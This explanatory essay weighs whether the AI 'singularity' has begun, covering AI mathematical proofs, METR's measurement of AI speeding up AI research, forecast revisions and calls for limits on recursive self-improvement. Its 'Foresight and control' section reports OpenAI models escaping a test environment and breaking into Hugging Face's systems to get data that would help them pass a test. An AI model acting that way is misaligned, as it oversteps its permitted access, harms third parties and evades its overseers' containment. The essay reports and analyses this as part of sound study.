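Musk and Hassabis gave no measure for testing their phrases, though "foothills" implies that most of the climb is still ahead. The Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe, made a claim that outsiders can check. Primack and Lawler (2026) first reported their letter to investors in August, in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. The brothers admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026), they defined it as a huge turning point in long-run trends, such as a marked rise in how fast people start companies.

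Stripe's own figures show a break. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled. New sign-ups rose by 50 percent, the largest jump ever, and the median new customer was earning 50 percent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. But these figures describe Stripe's customers, and national data show a smaller change. The Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20 percent more one-person firms than in 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The Collisons' definition is also broad enough to include 2020, when applications to start American businesses rose by about a quarter during the pandemic, though few people would call that a singularity.

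Clark made the fullest argument, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the text he published afterwards, describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper, but his criterion is the speed of progress, which Vinge later called only a plausible side effect of superhuman intelligence. His evidence included AI solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He called these the "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and he expected science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. These examples are evidence that AI has started to do science, but his criterion also requires the speed-up, most of which he placed in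 the future.

### Intelligence

The evidence that the singularity has begun, if intelligence defines it, is strongest in mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a sum over the entries of a matrix that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. Computers can find a determinant quickly, but the proofs show that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The question had been open since the late 1970s. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, also appeared that month.

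AI now finds proofs for problems like these, which many of the best mathematicians had spent years on without success, and the models had no answers to copy. Human experts also contributed less than one might expect. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that expertise can still enter through the choice of problem, the training and the checking of results.

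It is harder to say whether the models think better than mathematicians or only faster and for longer. A system might settle an old conjecture by trying millions of known techniques, without producing any idea that a person could not have had. It would then be superhuman only in Vinge's weak sense. At least one result looks stronger. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

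None of this meets Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. Computers can check a proof line by line, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn which attempts worked. Computers can't check in the same way whether a research question is worth asking, and the leading models did poorly when METR asked them to design new tests for AI. The proofs show superhuman ability in a field with exact answers. Programs reached that level in chess in 1997, but mathematics matters far more to the argument because people use it to design algorithms and machines. Researchers have also tried to measure how much the new ability helps with building better AI.

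### Self-improvement

AI clearly helps to build AI. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

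METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company's models were improving. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

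Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from released models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at those models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace.

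Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, attribute a 1.7-times speed-up to AI alone. This is 80 percent of METR's doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). They stress that this effect is much bigger than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, for example, progress at 1.7 times the old rate requires about 2.4 times as much research labour.

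The public record of AI research gives less support. By METR's count, AI had made five contributions by August to a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and these made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. METR says companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret, but in that case most of the evidence for a large speed-up is secret too.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra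 reads METR's report as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Recursive self-improvement has therefore begun in Ord's broad sense, which includes loops where people still do most of the work. A runaway process would require each gain to produce the next. In one forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's contribution rose from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November. That rise is consistent with compounding, but two uncertain figures are not enough to distinguish compounding from a one-time increase. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

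### The pace of technology outside AI

In August 2026 METR looked for acceleration in discoveries themselves. It collected counts and scores for many fields, going back years where it could, and checked whether the trend had steepened around January 2026.

| What METR tracked | Before | In 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
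| Security flaws in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August | Nearly 3 times |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | About 2 times |
| Strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 Elo points a year | No clear change | About the same |

The rise in known security flaws is real but easy to overrate, because the flaws were already in the software and part of the increase may come from companies spending much more on looking for them. In another series in METR's collection, the number of known flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers had used grew by only 10 percent. Attacks can come months after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may narrow.

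Counts of mathematics papers have the same weakness as Huebner's list of inventions, because a trivial result is weighted the same as a great one. METR also checked well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026, which it called weak evidence of acceleration. The results of October and November have made that evidence much stronger. Mathematics has sped up, although nobody has a good way to measure by how much.

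Algorithms are the exception. METR tracked seven measures of algorithmic progress, including file compression, chess programs and the best theoretical bound on the computation needed to multiply large matrices, and none clearly accelerated. This puzzled METR because a study in January had reported that a simple model advanced the state of the art on all five optimisation problems it attempted. METR suggested several possible reasons, including that such problems are harder for AI or that companies don't disclose their gains.

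In medicine, slow experiments can hold back progress even when drugs are designed quickly. According to Sanders, in September the company Insilico gave a lung drug it had created with generative AI to the first patient in a new trial. The trial is to enrol 320 patients and treat them over 52 weeks, a period that a more capable model could not have shortened.

Kurzweil's criterion is change so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow it. Mathematics comes close to meeting it, at least for now. Some mathematicians told Kahn that it would take months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's October papers. Nothing comparable has happened in drug development or chess programming.

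### Foresight and control

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasts swung repeatedly in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.
- In its spring update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved the date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
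- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their dates and said they felt somewhat more confident.
- In November, after METR's report, all the forecasters thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

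The August forecast failed within three months. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion. Others were surprised too. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covers several revisions, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

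This is weak evidence that foresight is getting shorter. METR's estimate is so uncertain that the true speed-up might be small enough to fit the August forecast. Some people also expected the speed-up. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR reported. If humanity's prediction horizon depends on the best-informed people, those inside the companies had not yet reached it.

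The forecasters also kept forecasting, although Vinge's wall would require them to stop. In November they used several methods, from extending trends in automation to discarding every run of their old model that did not match METR's figures. Their dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, a fairly narrow range for a technology without precedent. They could say very little about whether AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, fourteen months away, and gave it a 35 to 65 percent chance.

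Expectations about discovery have moved even further. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI models, which had memorised so much, had made no discoveries that he knew of. Sixteen months later, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that 99 percent of current mathematical questions would have answers by the end of 2026, a prediction METR quotes as an extreme view.

Companies have lost control of AI systems in particular incidents, but people have not lost control in general. Days before Altman said in July that we were in the singularity, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models were looking for data that would help them complete the test. This failure of containment was alarming,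 but OpenAI found out what had happened and reported it, so it was not the runaway beyond hope of control that Vinge described. People also remain indispensable, since even these forecasters do not think the superhuman researcher exists yet.

### The case that it has not begun

Economic output is the clearest evidence that the singularity has not begun, since growth is still far below Nordhaus's threshold. Altman would probably reject this test. He said on the December podcast that GDP might fall as AI makes things cheaper, while people's quality of life rises a great deal. He may be right, but anyone who agrees with him needs another measure of how much life has changed.

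Sanders reports that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complicated. Substantial evidence supports them. METR's estimate of acceleration covers well-specified tasks at one company and depends partly on data that the public cannot see. Benchmark scores can also accelerate without AI doing research. Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which human researchers had developed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring, Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

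These doubts are a strong objection to the claim that the world has changed, but a weaker one to the claim that AI research has. Todd wrote before METR's visit to Anthropic, and limits on energy or chips would not show that the present speed-up is an illusion. Sceptics also need a threshold, because "not yet" without a measure is as hard to test as Musk's claim. Those who define the singularity by output can point to the growth figures as evidence that it has not begun, and those who use Good's definition can point to work that models still do badly.

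### Altman's two statements

Altman said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, in July 2026 that it was inside the singularity, and in December 2026 that it was on the eve of the singularity. The December claim describes an earlier stage than the July one. AI did not get worse between the two, so he must have changed what he meant by "singularity".

In July he said that people were living through the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table", not very seriously. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. He also called the change "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no special date that would separate the time before the singularity from the time after it. In December he had in mind models much smarter than people, and thought of "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as a button that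 nobody had yet pressed. The July and December statements could both be true if AI already contributes to its own development but cannot yet continue it alone.

The difference matters because Altman now wants governments to act on it. He said he was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well for people, and called for limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. As a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this hard to accept, and he did not think the limits had to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too. An official enforcing such a limit would need to know what to measure and at what value to step in, which neither "in the singularity" nor "on the eve" specifies. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace specifies both, but METR could not be sure that the pace had doubled, even after eleven weeks inside the company.
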